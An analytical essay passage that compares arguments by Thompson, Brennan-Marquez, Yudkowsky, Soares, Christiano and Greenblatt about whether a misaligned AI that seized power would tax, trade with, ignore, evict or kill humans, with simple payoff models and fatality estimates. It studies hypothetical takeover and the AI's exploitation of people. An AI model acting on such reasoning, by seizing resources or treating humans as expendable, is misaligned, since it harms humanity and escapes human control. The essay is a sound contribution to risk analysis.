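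In the second case, one AI dominates everyone and people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an interest in its prosperity. People have little reason to produce much zinc again if the AI takes everything, but they keep producing if it only taxes them. The condition for taxing is the same as for skimming, so with the numbers above the AI must value the next period at least half as much as this one. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might bind itself to a fixed tax rate if people would then produce more.

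He applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could take from them over the years. The owner would have no such reason to feed anyone too old or ill to work.

In the third case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no interest in future production. People now move first, and can produce either a large surplus or just enough to live on. The AI's payoffs are S_a > E_a > I_a > s_a, where I_a is what it gets by ignoring people and s_a is now what it gets by stealing the little they have when they produce no surplus. Backward induction gives:

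1. If people have produced a surplus, the AI steals it.
2. If they have produced only enough to live on, stealing isn't worth the trouble. The AI can ignore them, or pay now for zinc that they will deliver later. Zinc that arrives later is worth βE_a to it, where β is less than 1, so it pays in advance if βE_a ≥ I_a.
3. People foresee all this, so they produce no surplus until the AI has paid.

If buying zinc is worth 6 to it and ignoring people is worth 3, the AI pays in advance whenever β is at least a half. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on people in west central Africa who traded with bandits.

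People deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI would seize what little they have. But Thompson gives the advance the same value whether or not people then do the work. If the work were a bigger burden than the seizure, people would do better to break their promise, and an AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay. His game ends on delivery, so the AI has no chance to take its payment back. It also can't threaten to hurt people unless they produce a surplus, as slave owners have usually done when people refused to work.

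### The three conditions for the worst outcome

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He also says people's welfare falls from case to case. The payoffs only partly support these claims.

| | If the AI is patient enough | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival AIs** | People lose part of their zinc each period | They lose everything once, then live under a rival that takes less |
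| **A single dominant AI** | People lose part of their zinc each period | They lose everything, every period |
| **Payment in advance** | People sell their zinc for the full price | The AI ignores them and they live on what they make for themselves |

If the AI is impatient, people do worse under a monopolist than among rivals, as Thompson says, but if it is patient, they do equally badly in both cases. Payment in advance then brings them E_h, their highest payoff, which they also get when they can punish theft. Even if the AI ignores them, he ranks their payoff above what they get when robbed.

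People do better in the last case largely because he assumes they act before the AI does. The monopolist's subjects could presumably refuse to produce a surplus too, but his model gives them no choices. Still, his conclusion that power and indifference don't guarantee disaster depends much more on whether the AI wants what people produce than on how the cases rank.

### Wolves, bees and jellyfish

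Kiel Brennan-Marquez reaches a similar conclusion from biology in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay argues that when powerful parties have conflicting goals, they usually cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other.

Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The wolves seem to keep other predators away, and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Bees have far less power than people, but people protect them because they pollinate crops. A swimmer who sees a jellyfish swims around it, and rival gangs often avoid fighting, which is expensive, by looking for new markets. People ignore most species in the sea.

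Brennan-Marquez argues that even if a superintelligence could wipe us out much more easily than one gang could wipe out another, its greater ability would also make avoidance and cooperation easier. That ability therefore gives us no reason to expect a worse mix of outcomes than we see in nature. People have never hired ants to inspect narrow pipes, for example, because we can't talk to them, whereas a superintelligence could talk to us.

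The survey of nature is biased because it leaves out species that stronger ones have wiped out. The essay also accepts that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest plants and animals. People resemble those species more than jellyfish, because farmers wanted the land under the forest, while we have little use for the water jellyfish live in.

Greater ability also makes it easier for a superintelligence to hire people or avoid them, but it may make hiring them unnecessary. For example, a company that could talk to ants might hire them to inspect its pipes until somebody built an ant-sized robot that could do the job.

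### A person on valuable land

Both arguments rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024). Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country ends up with the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

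The principle compares trading with not trading and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia invades. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to the settlers than the trade.

Suppose a person uses some land and energy to make goods worth 4 a year. With the same land and energy, an AI could make goods worth 10 a year after subtracting its other costs. As long as the person's ownership is secure, both can gain from a deal. If the AI rents the land and energy for 6 a year, the person is better off by 2 and the AI makes 4. The person could also work for the AI and earn more.

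If nobody can enforce the person's ownership, the AI has better options. It can take the land and make 10. Taxing the person would bring in less than 4, say 3, because the person has to eat.

This example attacks Thompson's assumption that theft reduces the AI's later income. He assumes that T_a > s_a, because people who have lost everything stop producing. But here the AI does the producing, and goes on making 10 a year after the person has gone. His condition for taxing becomes

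δ(10 − 10) ≥ 10 − 3

which is false however patient the AI is.

A patient AI can even be more dangerous than the short-sighted one that Thompson worries about. Suppose the AI would have to spend 40 on machinery to replace the person, and would then make 7 a year more than the tax would bring in. If it values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, the extra income is worth 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70, so it evicts the person. If it values each year's income at only half the previous year's, the extra income is worth 14, so it goes on collecting the tax.

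Thompson justifies his assumption by arguing that even an AI that was better than people at making zinc might have better uses for its attention, such as designing spacecraft, so it would leave the zinc to them. If running the land took attention worth another 8 elsewhere, the AI would make only 2 a year from it and would prefer the tax of 3. This could well be true of an early superintelligence that had few computers and needed people to run the power stations. But an AI can get more attention by running more copies of itself, which takes computers, land and energy. Eventually it might have plenty of attention and place a high value on the space that people occupy.

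The example weakens Thompson's other safeguards too. A rival AI that people fled to would also have to give up land for them to live on. Refusing to produce a surplus puts no pressure on an AI that wants people's land rather than their output. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to pollute less, but they would have to offer it something it wanted and couldn't take.

It is also a problem for the comparison with bees, which are safe only while we have no better way to pollinate crops. People might still keep what they own if the AIs relied on property law to deal with one another and couldn't easily exclude people from it. Otherwise, people would need the AIs to care about them.

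### How little concern might be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people or other sentient life could burn Earth's plants and animals for fuel. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people before they built another superintelligence that might compete with it. Soares accepts that we keep cows because we can't yet turn their matter into anything more useful. But horses became much rarer after the invention of the car, and he thinks many of those left owe their lives to people who like horses.

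Paul Christiano replied beneath the post that Soares should have asked how much the AI would gain. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Soares's own rough figure also suggests that the gain would be small. He recalled that burning a square metre of living things gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, so burning all life on Earth would gain the AI about ten days of Earth's sunlight. Christiano thought that keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, which is a tiny loss to an agent that expects to spread for billions of years.

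If sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, it would need to care about them only slightly to do so. By the reasoning of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem, an AI that stood to gain a billionth of all its resources from killing people would leave them alone if it valued their survival at more than a billionth of everything else it wanted. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that on helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks an AI's preferences will probably be messy, like ours, and that there are many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it.

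In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky writes that Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI would lose that share of the Sun's energy if it left a gap in its collectors for us. That share is within Christiano's range. Yudkowsky compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand it over. If he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money before paying for three billion things, and there are many more than that he could pay for.

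This is a good answer to people who think a superintelligence will spare us just because space is big, but a weak one to Christiano, who agrees that the AI would need some motive. People also aren't a random cause for an AI that learned from human writing and worked for human users. MIRI's article leaves the question of how likely an AI is to care about us to a separate argument. Soares likewise says his post is only about indifferent AI, though he adds that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as making it fully share our goals.

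An AI's slight concern for people would not protect them if sparing them required a large sacrifice. Christiano thinks people are most likely to die in a war between AIs, where a few days' delay could decide who wins. If sparing people lowered an AI's chance of winning everything by one percentage point, its expected loss would be a hundredth of everything it could win, which is ten million times more than a billionth. He also worries about weaker AIs, which might need to carry out threats or kill people to take over. Overall, he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

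Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, so he doubts there would be a long war. That should make him more hopeful on this point, since an AI without rivals can wait a month without being overtaken. But he thinks the winner would still fear a second superintelligence. Another commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using a negligible share of its resources.

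### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gives numerical estimates bearing on the dispute in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that AIs with goals their developers didn't want have already taken over, and considers three ways people might die.

The first is that the AIs' industry makes Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to prevent this. They might care about people, or they might expect aliens or other powerful beings to reward them for keeping people alive. He first puts the chance that a slight motive would fail at 20 per cent, because the AIs might be impatient, race one another, or neglect something that mattered so little to them. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that people have this protection. After allowing for the possibility of stronger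 concern, he estimates a 15 per cent chance that industry would cause extinction.

The second is that the AIs want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, which adds about a 4 per cent chance of extinction. The third is the takeover itself, which he expects to kill about a quarter of people on average if industry doesn't kill everyone. Overall, he arrives at about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

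0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt calls these numbers guesses, and the result depends heavily on the first one. A reader who accepted most of his reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader thought that developers who managed to make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too.

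Nobody has good evidence on which of them is closer to the truth. Christiano has pointed out that humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, care a little about weaker creatures. One example can't establish much, but it makes it hard to be confident that an AI wouldn't care about them at all.

### Survival, welfare and control

In "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer a more generous version of the argument. They suppose that an AI picks up a slight preference for free people getting what they want, and spends a billionth of the universe on it. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s forever, or decide that worms count as people and build a paradise for them.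 It might also edit people to suit its other preferences, just as many people who love nature would remove its parasites if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares think that few of the ways an AI could care about people are the right ones, and that an AI is unlikely to end up with one of those by chance.

Much of this concerns how well people would live or who would be in charge, whereas Christiano's argument was mainly about whether they would survive. An AI that enforced the morals of the 2020s, for example, would still keep people alive. It is much easier to believe that an AI would accidentally want people to exist than that it would accidentally want them to flourish on their own terms. Christiano doesn't claim otherwise, and he says he cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, not just whether people literally die.

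Survival can also mean very different things. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, while keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take a trillionth. An option between these is that the AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. If an AI cared just enough to keep digital copies, people would survive, assuming a copy counts as the same person, but they would lose almost everything else they valued.

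People could live well without being in control. Brennan-Marquez imagines AIs keeping people much as people keep Bengal cats, which no longer have to hunt for food. Thompson's monopolist would look after productive workers, but they would have no vote on the tax rate. People keep real power over what happens to them only in Thompson's first case, where the AI fears punishment, and he assumes from the outset that they have it.

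If people lost control, their survival and welfare would also be at risk later. A patient monopolist might treat people well for a century, then stop once it invented a machine that used their land better. An AI that wanted humanity to continue might decide that ten thousand people were enough, and the other eight billion would have no way to change its mind.
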